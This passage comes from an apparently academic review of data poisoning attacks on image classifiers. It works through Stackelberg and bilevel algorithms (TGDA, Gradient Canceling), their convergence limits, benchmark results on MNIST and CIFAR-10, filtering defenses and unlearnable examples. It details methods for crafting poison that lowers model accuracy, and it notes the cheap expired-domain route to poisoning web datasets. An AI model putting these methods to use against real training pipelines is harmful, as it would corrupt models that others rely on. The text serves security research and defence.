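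Even where the series converges, the two algorithms can take different steps, because infinite unrolling evaluates the gradient at the fully trained model and TGDA evaluates it at the learner's current model. When the estimate in the example has reached only 0.096, TGDA's gradient is 0.0037 and the infinitely unrolled gradient is 0.0074. The remark is therefore correct for a learner who has already reached an isolated minimum, but during training it describes the gradient formula better than the steps the algorithm takes.

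Finite unrolling has an advantage of its own. If the learner really does train for a fixed number of steps from a known start, unrolling the entire run gives the exact effect of the poison on the resulting model, whether or not that model is at a minimum. The cost is the difficulty. Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2019), in *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games*, worked out two ways to do the calculation, for a game in which the defender leads and the attacker follows:

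- The backward method runs the follower's $T$ steps, stores every intermediate state, and then works back from the last step to the first. Its running time is proportional to $T$ and so is its memory.
- The forward method updates the derivative $dw^{(j)}/dx$ alongside the state itself and overwrites both at each step. It needs no stored history, but its running time is also multiplied by the number of coordinates in the follower's action.

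On a test game with a known equilibrium, the forward method's running time grew in proportion to the number of dimensions, while the backward method's stayed roughly constant. In poisoning, the follower's action is the full set of a network's parameters, so the forward method is usually impractical. The backward method has to store the parameters from every training step. With 10 million parameters at four bytes each, 1,000 steps take 40 gigabytes. TGDA stores only the current parameters and a few vectors of the same size.

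### Follow-the-ridge and gradient-descent-Newton

TGDA corrects the leader's step for the follower's reaction, but the follower still takes a plain gradient step. Two related algorithms also improve the follower's step.

The best responses $w_*(x)$ form a curve or surface, which Wang, Zhang and Ba (2019), in *On Solving Minimax Optimization Locally*, call the ridge. They point out that gradient descent ascent drifts off it. If the follower is on the ridge, its gradient is zero and it stays put, but the leader's step moves the ridge. Their algorithm, follow-the-ridge, adds a correction that carries the follower along. For a maximizing attacker and a minimizing learner, the updates are

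$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\alpha D_x\ell,\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t-\beta\nabla_w f-H^{-1}C\,(x_{t+1}-x_t).$$

Lu and colleagues print the correction with a plus sign, but the sign should be minus when the leader ascends. In the averaging example, the minus sign makes the estimate rise when the points move up, as it would after retraining.

Gradient-descent-Newton, which Zhang and colleagues propose, replaces the follower's gradient step with a Newton step, a jump to the point where the minimum would be if the loss were exactly quadratic:

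$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\alpha D_x\ell,\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t-H^{-1}\nabla_w f(x_{t+1},w_t).$$

Suppose the attacker in the averaging example moves its points from 5 to 6, which changes the learner's best response to 0.231. The table gives the learner's next estimate from two starting points, one on the ridge and one off it, with $\beta=1/416$ where it applies.

| Algorithm | From 0.192 (on the ridge) | From 0.100 (off the ridge) |
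|---|---|---|
| TGDA | 0.192 | 0.146 |
| Follow-the-ridge | 0.231 | 0.185 |
| Gradient-descent-Newton | 0.231 | 0.231 |

Follow-the-ridge tracks the follower's best response as it changes, but reduces any existing distance from it no faster than gradient descent does. The Newton step eliminates that distance in a single update, but only because this loss is quadratic.

Zhang and colleagues show that in zero-sum games, TGDA and follow-the-ridge are both first-order approximations of gradient-descent-Newton. They also converge at the same rate near a solution. The rate depends on the condition number $\kappa$, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. With the best step size, each gradient step multiplies the remaining error by

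$$\frac{\kappa-1}{\kappa+1}.$$

At a condition number of $\kappa=10{,}000$, it takes about 3,500 steps to halve the error. Such values are easy to reach. Zhang and colleagues measured one above 10,000 when a small model learned to imitate a two-dimensional bell curve and another tried to tell its samples from real ones. TGDA and follow-the-ridge converge at the slower of the leader's rate and the follower's. Gradient-descent-Newton's rate depends only on the leader's condition number, because a Newton step is insensitive to how the follower's loss is stretched.

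In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, gradient-descent-Newton converged much faster than TGDA and took less time per pass through the digits (4.46 seconds). Lu and colleagues nevertheless chose TGDA for poisoning because it appeared most effective in their preliminary experiments. Both findings can be true, since fast convergence near a solution helps an attacker little if the attack never gets close to one.

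### What the convergence theorems cover

Zhang and colleagues trace both TGDA and follow-the-ridge to two 1974 papers by Evtushenko. Evtushenko proved that the methods converge at a linear rate near a suitable solution, so the error shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step. The proofs required both players to use the same step size, and they didn't give the rate or the size of the region from which convergence is guaranteed. Zhang and colleagues supply the exact rates.

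At a suitable solution, both gradients must be zero. The training loss must also curve upward in every direction around the learner's parameters, and the attacker's objective, with retraining taken into account, must curve downward in every direction around the poison. The averaging example has no such point. Its only stationary point is $x=0$, where the attacker's objective curves upward. The harmful placements at 10 and −10 are solutions only because the attacker isn't allowed to go further, and the total gradient at 10 is still 0.0148. Pixel values have limits too, so the best poisoned images may also lie at the edge of what is allowed, where these theorems don't apply.

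Evtushenko's results and most of Zhang and colleagues' concern zero-sum games. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, treat games with separate objectives, as the poisoning game has. They also allow noisy gradients. Their main result for TGDA requires that:

- for every action of the leader, the follower's gradient descent leads to a single best response, which changes smoothly with that action;
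- the leader learns more slowly than the follower, with a ratio of step sizes that tends to zero;
- each player's gradient estimate is correct on average;
- the leader's own dynamics, with the follower always at its best response, have a stable resting point that attracts every start.

The players then converge with probability one to a stable point of the dynamics, provided their actions stay bounded. In a local version of this result, the conditions need to hold only near a solution, provided the players start close enough to it.

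Fiez and colleagues prove that every such stable point in a zero-sum game is a local Stackelberg equilibrium. They warn that when the game is not zero-sum, the algorithm can settle at a point that is not a Stackelberg equilibrium, and it may also cycle. The stronger guarantee therefore applies to the zero-sum game, which works badly as an attack on neural networks. For the bilevel problem that attackers want to solve, convergence alone is weak evidence that the poison is even locally optimal.

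The other conditions are also hard to meet. Lu and colleagues use fixed step sizes, 0.01 for the attacker and 0.1 for the learner, and by default the learner takes 20 steps for each of the attacker's. Their attacker is slower, as the theory recommends, but the ratio of the step sizes does not shrink. They also compute gradients on batches of data, 1,000 images at a time for MNIST. An ordinary gradient from a random batch is correct on average, but a total gradient generally isn't, because it contains the inverse of the curvature. If the curvature is 100 on half of the batches and 300 on the other half, the average curvature is 200, whose inverse is 0.005, but the average of the two inverses is 0.0067. An attacker who works batch by batch would then overestimate the learner's reaction by a third on average.

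### Where neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation of the total gradient needs an invertible Hessian. When a network has infinitely many minimizers, its parameters can usually move in some directions without any effect on the training loss. The Hessian is then singular, meaning that it has no inverse. An invented example with two parameters shows the consequence. Let the training loss be $(w_1+w_2-x)^2$. Every pair that sums to $x$ is a minimum, and differentiating the stationarity condition yields only

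$$\frac{dw_1}{dx}+\frac{dw_2}{dx}=1.$$

The learner might respond to a change in $x$ by moving $w_1$ alone, $w_2$ alone or both. If the validation loss depends only on $w_1$, the attacker's gradient could take any value. Gradient descent determines the response because it always moves the two parameters equally, but this is a property of the training procedure and cannot be derived from the stationarity condition.

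A common repair is damping, which replaces $H$ with $H+\lambda I$ for some small positive $\lambda$. In the two-parameter example, the damped formula gives each parameter a reaction of $2/(4+\lambda)$, close to the true value of one half, so damping can recover the reaction under gradient descent. Too much damping, however, understates the learner's reaction. In the averaging example, $\lambda=208$ would halve the predicted reaction. When $\lambda$ is very large, the damped total gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient from a single unrolled step, and the attacker again plans as if the learner barely retrains. Arbel and Mairal, who introduced selection maps, take a more principled approach. They prove that differentiating the stationarity condition remains valid at certain degenerate minima, once a selection map specifies which minimum the learner reaches.

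Negative curvature is a more serious problem. In the middle of training, a network may be at a point where the loss curves upward in some directions and downward in others, so the Hessian of the loss is indefinite. The stationarity condition holds at minima, maxima and saddle points, and the formula does not distinguish between them. If the curvature in the averaging example were −208 instead of 208, the predicted reaction would be −1/26, and the attacker would move its points in the wrong direction. Conjugate gradient also assumes positive curvature and can break down without it.

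Newton steps for the follower are particularly prone to converging to the wrong stationary point. Zhang and colleagues give the example $(x^2+1)(2+\sin y)$, which the leader minimizes over $x$ and the follower maximizes over $y$. The follower's best response is $y=\pi/2$, and its worst is $y=-\pi/2$. When $y$ starts near $-\pi/2$, the Newton methods converge to that point, while the first-order methods tested reach $\pi/2$. Zhang and colleagues suggest starting with gradient steps and switching to Newton steps near a solution, or damping the Newton steps.

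Unfinished training causes errors even where the curvature is positive. Zhang and colleagues prove that, near a solution, the follower's distance from its best response is at most the size of its gradient divided by the smallest curvature. This distance can be large in a nearly flat direction. If the gradient has size 0.01 and the smallest curvature is 0.0001, the bound allows the parameters to be up to 100 units from where training would end. A training loss that has almost stopped falling is therefore poor evidence that the total gradient is accurate.

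The last difficulty comes from warm starts. After each change to the poison, TGDA continues training from the learner's previous parameters instead of retraining from scratch. When the training loss has many minimizers, the parameters can still reflect earlier versions of the poison. Suppose that a learner starts at $(w_1,w_2)=(0,0)$ and that the first version of the poison gives it the training loss $(w_1-1)^2$. It moves to $(1,0)$. The attacker then changes the poison so that the loss becomes $(w_2-1)^2$. A warm-started learner ends at $(1,1)$, but a learner who trains from scratch on the second version ends at $(0,1)$. The attacker would wrongly attribute the change in $w_1$ to the final poison, which is the only version the real learner receives.

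Vicol and colleagues found that warm-started parameters can store a surprising amount of information about the leader's objective in this way. To see whether this affected their attack, Lu and colleagues compared their usual procedure with a "cold-start" version that returns to the clean model at each update. In both cases they tested the finished poison on a model trained from scratch. The warm start did more damage on all three MNIST models. On the convolutional network, for example, it lowered accuracy by 1.11 points, compared with 0.80 for the cold start. They took this as a sign that their attacker's problem is not highly overparameterized. But their cold-start rule applies only one gradient step to the clean parameters, however often the algorithm repeats it, so the cold-started learner also trains less on the poison. This alone could account for the weaker attack.

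## How well the attack works on neural networks

The convergence theorems don't cover neural networks as people train them in practice, so the evidence for TGDA comes from experiments. In 2022, Lu and colleagues tested it on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes. They used the full datasets, whereas several earlier papers had poisoned only the 1s and 7s of MNIST, or a sample of 1,000 images. This made the test harder, since two older attacks they tried on the 1s and 7s, with the budget fixed at 3%, became weaker as the training set grew.

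### A generator that makes all the poison at once

The attacker's neural network, called the generator, takes a clean image and its label and outputs an altered image, which goes into the training set under the original label. An altered image of a 7 is still labeled 7, so someone who checks the labels may notice nothing wrong.

The experiment has three stages:

1. *Pretraining.* The generator learns to reproduce clean images, so that its first poison resembles real data. The learner trains on clean data until it converges, and its test accuracy becomes the baseline.
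2. *Attack.* The two networks play against each other for 200 rounds of training, with the default of 20 learner steps per generator step.
3. *Testing.* The finished generator produces the poison, and a new learner trains from scratch on the clean and poisoned data, with the same settings as in pretraining. The accuracy drop compares this learner with the baseline.

The third stage is the real test, because the learner in the second stage is only the attacker's simulation of its victim.

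Most older attacks optimize poisoned images one after another, so doubling the budget about doubles the running time. TGDA instead optimizes the generator's parameters, whose number stays the same whether the generator produces 1,260 images or 42,000. With a fixed batch size, each update also takes the same time. This is why Lu and colleagues can say that the running time does not grow with ε, although a full pass through a larger combined dataset would still take longer.

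### Results with 3% poison

The table gives the accuracy drops on MNIST in percentage points and, in parentheses, the hours each attack took to compute. The two training-loss attacks come from Steinhardt and colleagues (without a decoy) and Koh and colleagues (with a decoy). Back-gradient, a 2017 attack by Muñoz-González and colleagues, unrolls the learner's training.

| Attack | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
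|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 1.52 (0) | 0.05 (0) | 0.01 (0) |
| Training loss, no decoy | 2.55 (0.7) | −0.03 (13) | −0.42 (63) |
| Training loss, decoy | 2.79 (19) | 0.22 (73) | 0.08 (246) |
| Back-gradient | 2.53 (27) | 0.37 (239) | 0.11 (2,153) |
| TGDA | 2.79 (1.1) | 1.50 (15) | 1.11 (75) |

(A few of the drops printed in the paper don't match its accuracies. The figures here follow the accuracies.)

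On logistic regression, TGDA only ties with the best older attack. It does better on the two networks, where no other attack lowered accuracy by even half a point. In separate tests on CIFAR-10, TGDA lowered accuracy by 4.29 points on a small convolutional network and by 5.54 points on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers. Label flipping lowered it by 0.45 and 0.16 points, and MetaPoison, a targeted attack that Lu and colleagues adapted for the comparison, lowered it by 1.30 and 2.05.

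Back-gradient is the only earlier attack that TGDA beat by at least an order of magnitude in every speed comparison. It needed about 90 days for the convolutional network. Lu and colleagues claim that speedup over earlier attacks in general, but the training-loss attack without a decoy was faster than TGDA on all three MNIST models, and MetaPoison was faster on both CIFAR-10 models, taking 108 hours on ResNet-18 against TGDA's 162. To run TGDA on a network of that size, they had to split the data into eight parts and attack each part on a separate processor. Each attack was therefore designed for a learner with only an eighth of the data, which makes the 5.54-point drop more surprising.

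They also conclude that neural networks are more robust than logistic regression, and that convolutional networks are the most robust. On MNIST, this is true if robustness is measured by how many percentage points the error rate rises. But the attack increased the convolutional network's errors by a larger factor. Its error rate rose from 0.87% to 1.98%, a factor of 2.3, while that of logistic regression rose from 7.65% to 10.44%, a factor of 1.4. The convolutional network was still the more accurate of the two after the attack.

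### What the attack depends on

Without pretraining for the generator, the drops shrank to 0.26 points on logistic regression, 0.57 on the three-layer network and 0.41 on the convolutional one. The poisoned images also looked nothing like digits. Lu and colleagues infer that poison has to resemble clean data to work. A simpler explanation is that following the total gradient only improves the attack locally, and an untrained generator is a bad starting point. Their later attack, described below, does more damage when its images stray outside the normal range, so resemblance to clean data isn't what makes poison harmful, though it does help poison get past a filter.

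They also varied the number of steps that each player takes per round:

| Attacker steps | Learner steps | Logistic regression | Three-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.38 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 20 | 2.79 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 1 | 3.06 | 1.71 |
| 20 | 20 | 2.57 | 1.19 |

If the simulated learner never responds to the poison, the attack has almost no effect. The same was true in the averaging example, where the total gradient was zero as long as the learner kept its clean estimate. The other rows are harder to explain, because in convergence theory the leader should learn more slowly than the follower, but the most damaging setting gave the attacker 20 steps for each of the learner's. Presumably that setting isn't the default because it took ten times as much computation.

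With 33 times as much poison, TGDA did only three to four times as much damage. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) reports that accuracy on ResNet-18 dropped by 5.54 points at ε = 0.03, 6.28 at ε = 0.1 and 17.21 at ε = 1, where half of the combined dataset is poison. On the MNIST convolutional network, the drops at the same budgets were 1.11, 1.31 and 4.76 points.

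### Unknown models and filters

The attacker in these tests knows which model the learner will train. To see what happens when it guesses wrong, Lu and colleagues made poison against each MNIST model and then used it on all three:

| Poison made against | Drop on logistic regression | Drop on three-layer network | Drop on convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
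| Three-layer network | 0.13 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
| Convolutional network | 3.22 | 1.47 | 1.11 |

The convolutional network seems to be the best target for an attacker who doesn't know which model the learner uses. Poison made against it worked on all the models, while poison made against logistic regression barely harmed the networks.

Three of the defenses they tested are filters that remove 3% of the training points before the final training. That is enough to remove all of the poison if the filter can find it. One filter removes the points with the highest loss, and another removes those with the most influence on the model. The third, Sever, computes the gradient that each point contributes to training, finds the direction in which these gradients vary most, and removes the points that stand out along it. The fourth defense, MaxUp, makes randomly perturbed copies of the training data and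 trains the model on the copies with the highest loss.

| Defense | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 |
| Highest loss | 2.56 | 1.49 | 1.10 |
| Most influence | 2.45 | 1.48 | 1.10 |
| Sever | 2.13 | 1.32 | 0.98 |
| MaxUp | 2.77 | 1.50 | 1.11 |

Sever was the best of the four defenses. Lu and colleagues write that it significantly reduces the attack's effectiveness, but it prevented only 24% of the damage to logistic regression and 12% of the damage to each network. The attacker hadn't prepared for any of these defenses, and an attacker who included the filter in the inner problem might do more damage than the table shows.

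### Did the attack find an equilibrium?

At an equilibrium, the attacker would have no better move, but the transfer table shows one. Against logistic regression, the attacker could have used the poison made for the convolutional network, which has the same size and comes from the same kind of generator. The learner would then have lost 3.22 points instead of 2.79. With more attacker steps, it would have lost 3.06. Both gaps are several times the standard deviation between runs (0.07 points), so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

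The attacker maximizes validation loss, not the accuracy drop, so the 2022 poison could in principle have produced a higher loss than later attacks even though it lowered accuracy less. But the attacker ultimately cares about accuracy, and later attacks lowered it so much further that the 2022 poison can hardly have been close to the best available.

Logistic regression is also the case where an equilibrium should be easiest to find. Its training loss is convex, so the learner's response is comparatively simple to predict, and negative curvature and multiple minima are not a concern. The shortfall there probably comes from the attacker's problem, which is not convex even when the learner's is. TGDA may have stopped at a local maximum or stopped too early, but accuracy figures alone are not enough to tell which.

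The 2022 results are therefore lower bounds on how much accuracy a network can lose to 3% poison, and they don't rule out a more damaging attack.

### Choosing the bad model first

A year later, Lu and colleagues showed how loose those bounds were. They first changed a trained model's parameters directly, without poisoned data, in the direction that raises the loss fastest. On the MNIST convolutional network, a relative change of 0.5 in the parameters lowered accuracy by 24.78 points. TGDA had changed the parameters more, by 0.74, but had lowered accuracy by only 1.11 points because it moved them in a fairly harmless direction.

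Their new attack, Gradient Canceling, starts from such a damaged model and looks for poison that would make the learner train its way there. It refines an earlier attack by Koh and colleagues. Let $\hat w$ be the target parameters, and let $g(D)$ be the average gradient of the loss on a dataset $D$ at $\hat w$. Training can come to rest at $\hat w$ only if the gradients from the clean and poisoned data cancel out:

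$$g(D_{tr})+\varepsilon\,g(D_p)=0.$$

The attacker adjusts the poison to minimize $\tfrac12\lVert g(D_{tr})+\varepsilon\,g(D_p)\rVert^2$. The target stays fixed, so the attacker doesn't have to simulate retraining or invert a Hessian. Label flipping had failed to produce a decoy for neural networks, but changing the parameters directly produced one.

In the averaging example, with 100 clean points that sum to 0 and four poisoned ones, the gradients cancel at a target estimate $\hat w$ when the poisoned points sum to $104\,\hat w$. A target of 0.25 requires a sum of 26, for instance four points at 6.5. A target of 0.5 requires a sum of 52, which is impossible because four points between −10 and 10 sum to at most 40. The attacker would need six points, or ε = 0.06, to reach that target.

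Classifiers can have a limit of this kind even when poisoned points may lie anywhere. For logistic regression with two classes, Lu and colleagues prove that the attacker can reach a target only if

$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \tau=\max\left\{\frac{\langle \hat w,\,g(D_{tr})\rangle}{0.278},\ 0\right\}.$$

The inner product $\langle \hat w,\,g(D_{tr})\rangle$ measures how strongly the clean data pull the target's parameters back toward zero. Under the logistic loss, a poisoned point can push the other way with a strength of at most about 0.278, however extreme it is. If the clean pull is 0.05, the attacker needs a budget of at least 18%. In least-squares regression, a single extreme point can push as hard as the attacker likes.

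τ is the budget for reaching one particular bad model, so poison below that level isn't necessarily safe. An attacker who falls short of that model can still do a lot of harm. For the convolutional network, the reported τ was 0.98, yet Gradient Canceling lowered the network's accuracy by 9.55 points at ε = 0.03. The reported values also aren't strict limits for ten-class problems. The limit that Lu and colleagues can prove for ten classes is about a quarter as high, but they report the two-class formula because it predicts their results better. In one case, their target was the logistic regression model that TGDA had produced at ε = 1, and the formula gave τ = 2.33, more than twice the budget TGDA had used.

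The accuracy drops at ε = 0.03 on MNIST were:

| Model | TGDA | Gradient Canceling | Clipped | Clipped, with Sever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 22.97 | 11.28 | 9.66 |
| Three-layer network | 1.50 | 6.10 | 3.25 | 2.26 |
| Convolutional network | 1.11 | 9.55 | 5.87 | 4.36 |

"Clipped" means that the attacker forces the poisoned pixels into the range of the clean data. This matters in practice because an attacker who plants ordinary image files on websites can't give a pixel a value that the file format doesn't allow. Clipping roughly halves the damage, but the clipped attack still does about five times as much damage as TGDA on the convolutional network, and about four times as much after Sever.

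On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, the drop rose from 5.54 points with TGDA to 13.73 with Gradient Canceling. On ResNet-34 with TinyImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, it rose from 4.42 to 13.22. These figures come from the same comparison as the unclipped MNIST results, so they probably overstate the drop that valid image files could cause.

Gradient Canceling is not optimal either, because its effect depends on the target parameters, and nobody has shown how to choose the best ones. Halving all the parameters of a linear classifier leaves its decisions unchanged but makes it less confident, and less confident models are easier to reach by poisoning. When Lu and colleagues halved their target parameters, the accuracy drop at ε = 0.03 rose from 22.97 to 44.11 points for logistic regression and from 9.55 to 12.03 points for the convolutional network.

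Deep Partition Aggregation, a defense with a mathematical guarantee, splits the training data into many parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by vote, so a poisoned point can corrupt only one vote. With a budget of 0.8%, Gradient Canceling lowered the undefended convolutional network's accuracy from 99.13% to 96.36%. With 1,200 parts, the defense limited the drop to 1.66 points, but the defended network was only 95.53% accurate even on clean data, which is worse than the undefended network under attack. The defense was worthwhile for logistic regression, which loses less accuracy from the splitting and more from the attack.

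### Poisoning a model built on pretrained features

Many practitioners now download a feature extractor, a network that someone else has trained to turn images into useful lists of numbers, and train only a linear classifier on top. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked whether an attacker can still do damage when the extractor is fixed and trustworthy.

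With ε = 0.03 and no restrictions on the poisoned images, Gradient Canceling lowered the learner's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 29.54 points when the extractor had been trained on CIFAR-10, and by 39.35 points when it had been trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. But the poisoned images were visual noise, with values about 100 times larger than those of clean images in the case of the CIFAR-10 extractor, and a simple check would catch them. When the attacker had to clip the images and keep them close to real ones, the drops shrank to 2.50 and 4.40 points. The same restrictions weakened TGDA less, reducing its drops from 4.28 to 2.19 points and from 5.19 to 3.32.

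The restricted attack is weak because the attacker has to find suitable images and suitable features at the same time. Lu and colleagues split this into steps: the attacker picks a bad linear classifier, finds features that would lead the learner to it, and then searches for realistic images that produce those features. This raised the accuracy drops with the CIFAR-10 extractor to between 6.30 and 14.37 points, depending on how closely the images had to resemble real ones. With the ImageNet extractor, the drops were 21.53 and 33.45 points at two settings. About a tenth of the poisoned ImageNet images had abnormal pixel values, so filtering may easily prevent part of that damage.

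Learners therefore seem to be more vulnerable when they reuse an extractor on a different kind of data than when they use it on the data it was trained on. The ImageNet version was the more accurate of the two before the attack (93.03% against 89.71%), so a weaker clean model doesn't explain the difference.

### How strong these attacks are now

In the doctoral thesis *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild*, which includes this work, Lu (2025) recalls that researchers in 2022 widely considered indiscriminate poisoning harmless to deep networks. Lu now thinks that view was premature, and results since 2023 support this. Lu also states that the loss of accuracy in the 2022 experiments was consistently smaller than the attacker's budget, which is true for MNIST but not for CIFAR-10, where a 3% budget lowered accuracy by 4.29 and 5.54 points.

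Two more recent papers do not update the figures for indiscriminate attacks on neural networks. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares label flipping and backdoors on logistic regression, linear support vector machines and random forests, none of which are neural networks. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) reexamines attacks on individual test examples.

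Evidence from 2022 to 2024 suggests that an attacker with a 3% poisoning budget can lower a small network's accuracy on MNIST by roughly 3 to 6 percentage points using valid images, and a ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at least 5 points. A classifier on top of a fixed feature extractor can lose 10 points or more. All of these attackers had the learner's clean training data and, except in the transfer tests, knew its model and training procedure.

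The 3% budget is large for data from the open web. Lu cites an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that $60 is enough to poison about 40,000 samples of a web-scale image dataset. Such datasets consist of links, and an attacker can buy the expired domains that some of them point to. Those 40,000 samples would be 0.01% of a dataset of 400 million images. The smallest budget in the experiments above is 0.8%, which is 80 times larger.

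## Games in which the whole training set is altered

An attacker who injects poison has to overcome the clean data that remain in the training set. Someone who publishes photographs as unlearnable examples can alter all of them, so that no clean data remain, usually to stop others from training on them without permission. The publisher is still the attacker in the game, because they alter training data to harm the model, and whoever trains on the photographs is the learner.

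Write $x_i$ for an image, $y_i$ for its label and $\sigma_i$ for the alteration. The publisher's problem is

$$\max_{\sigma}\ \mathcal{L}(D_v,w_*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w_*\in\arg\min_w\ \mathcal{L}(D_p,w),\qquad D_p=\{(x_i+\sigma_i,\,y_i)\},\quad \lVert\sigma_i\rVert_\infty\le r.$$

The learner's loss no longer includes the clean set $D_{tr}$, so the only real content available to the learner is what the altered images still show. A limit $r$ on the size of each alteration replaces the poisoning budget. Most experiments use $r=8/255$, so each color value in a pixel can change by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

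### Raising or lowering the training loss

The objection to the zero-sum reduction was that the loss on the clean points can stay low. With no clean points left in training, Lu and colleagues use the reduction after all:

$$\max_{D_p}\ \min_w\ \mathcal{L}(D_p,w).$$

This form also takes much less computation to solve. The alterations appear directly in the loss that the publisher wants to raise. At a fully trained model, its gradient with respect to the parameters is zero, so the part of the total gradient that needs the inverse Hessian drops out. With this simplification, TGDA took 1.8 hours to alter all of CIFAR-10 against ResNet-18, compared with 162 hours for the injection attack.

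The reduction can still fail for other reasons. Suppose a learner estimates a mean by averaging 100 points, half of them at 1 and half at −1, and the publisher may move each point by up to 0.1. Moving every point up by 0.1 does the most harm, shifting the estimate from 0 to 0.1. A publisher who maximizes the training loss instead moves the points to 1.1 and −1.1, which leaves the estimate at 0. The justification for using the reduction on neural networks therefore comes from experiments.

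Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, had already tried the opposite sign:

$$\min_w\ \min_{\sigma}\ \mathcal{L}(D_p,w).$$

Their publisher *lowers* the training loss, with alterations they call error-minimizing noise. (In the averaging example, this would pull the points in to 0.9 and −0.9 and also do no harm.) They train a stand-in model for a few steps, adjust the noise to lower that model's loss, and repeat until the model makes almost no errors on the altered images. They warn that the model's training steps must be limited. A model trained for longer would presumably learn the real content, leaving little loss for the noise to lower.

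A network learns from an example only while the example still produces loss. If the noise makes the label easy to predict, the loss soon falls to nearly zero, and the network never has to learn what a ship or a bird looks like. The publisher and the learner both want low loss on the altered data, so they conflict only on clean images, which lack the noise. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% accuracy, a ResNet-18 trained on altered images reached 19.93% on clean test images when each image had its own noise, and 16.42% when all images of a class shared the same noise. When trained on clean images, it reached about 95%.

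Noise that raises the loss can also work. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) describes a method that pushes each image toward a wrong class, as judged by a fixed model. In a face-recognition test, the method lowered accuracy on the protected people to 8%, half the figure for error-minimizing noise. Other methods skip the optimization. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested one that adds patterns simple enough for a linear classifier to sort by label, and a ResNet-18 trained on the altered data reached only 13.54% accuracy. Whether the noise raises or lowers the loss seems to matter less than whether it contains a pattern that predicts the label.

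### A Stackelberg game with separate objectives

Liu, Wang and Gao (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator*, returned to separate objectives for the two players. The leader is a publisher who chooses a rule $A$ that assigns each labeled image an alteration of at most 8/255. The follower is a learner who chooses parameters $w$. Both players minimize a cost, and the learner's is its average loss on the altered training set $S$:

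$$J_c(A,w)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in S}\big[\mathcal{L}_c(x+A(x,y),\,y;\,w)\big].$$

Because training rarely finds the exact minimum, the learner may end up with any model whose cost is within some margin $\eta$ of the lowest possible:

$$BR_\eta(A)=\big\{w:\ J_c(A,w)<\inf_{w'}J_c(A,w')+\eta\big\}.$$

The publisher's cost is the negative of the model's loss on the clean distribution $\mathcal{D}$, taken for the model in this set that does best there:

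$$J_a(A)=\sup_{w\in BR_\eta(A)}\ -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{L}_a(x,y;\,w)\big].$$

This publisher is therefore a pessimist in the sense introduced earlier.

Liu and colleagues prove that the game has an equilibrium if both losses are continuous and the parameters lie in a closed, bounded region. With exact best responses, a publisher could find better and better alterations whose limit gives the learner an additional, much more accurate best response, so that no alteration is the best. The margin $\eta$ prevents this in the proof, because any model available to the learner at the limit is also available just before it. The theorem doesn't guarantee any damage, since it would also hold for a publisher who could not alter anything.

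To compute an equilibrium, Liu and colleagues first change the publisher's loss. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, has no upper limit, and a publisher who tries to maximize it gets exploding gradients. Their replacement is

$$\mathcal{L}_{sur}(x,y;w)=-\max_{k\ne y}\ \mathcal{L}_{ce}(x,k;w),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{ce}(x,k;w)$ is the cross-entropy if $k$ were the correct label. With ten classes it can't exceed $-\log 9$, which it reaches when the model gives the true label probability 0 and each wrong label 1/9.

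The publisher's rule $A$ is a neural network that generates the alterations. The algorithm avoids second derivatives by measuring how far the simulated learner is from being fully trained:

$$q(A,w)=J_c(A,w)-\min_{w'}J_c(A,w').$$

The attack estimates the minimum by running ten training steps from the current model. Each round then updates both the simulated learner and the generator. The simulated learner moves toward parameters that do badly on clean images, while keeping $q$ small. The generator changes the data so that this bad model fits them better, compared with the model that ten more training steps would produce. If this succeeds, training on the altered data leads to the bad model. Gradient Canceling has the same aim but fixes the bad model in advance.

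The algorithm solves a slightly different game from the one in the theorem. In the algorithm's version, the publisher chooses both the alterations and the model, as long as the model is a best response. This is the optimistic assumption, whereas the existence proof uses the pessimistic one.

The results, as a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images, were:

| Alteration | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
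| None | 92.36% | 70.59% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 10.16% | 1.90% |
| Game-based generator | 13.25% | 8.35% |
| Error-maximizing noise | 20.28% | 15.40% |

An equilibrium should be at least as harmful as any other alteration of the same size, yet error-minimizing noise, which isn't designed to reach an equilibrium, did more damage than the generator's alterations. The generator may be unable to produce the best alterations, the replacement loss may be optimized by slightly different ones, or the algorithm may have stopped before reaching an equilibrium. The generator's practical advantage is that a publisher can reuse it on new images. When Liu and colleagues trained it on 60% of CIFAR-10 and then used it to alter the whole dataset, accuracy was still only about 20%.

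### Why accuracy collapses only at the end

All of these figures are for a learner with no clean images. Lu and colleagues report results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 when the publisher alters only part of the training set. The last column comes from Huang and colleagues, who also trained the network on the unaltered part alone.

| Share altered | Error-minimizing noise | TGDA | Clean part alone |
|---|---|---|---|
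| 0% | 94.95% | 94.95% | 94.95% |
| 20% | 94.38% | 93.22% | 93.75% |
| 40% | 93.10% | 92.80% | 92.56% |
| 60% | 91.90% | 91.85% | 89.77% |
| 80% | 86.85% | 85.77% | 84.30% |
| 100% | 19.93% | 16.65% | – |

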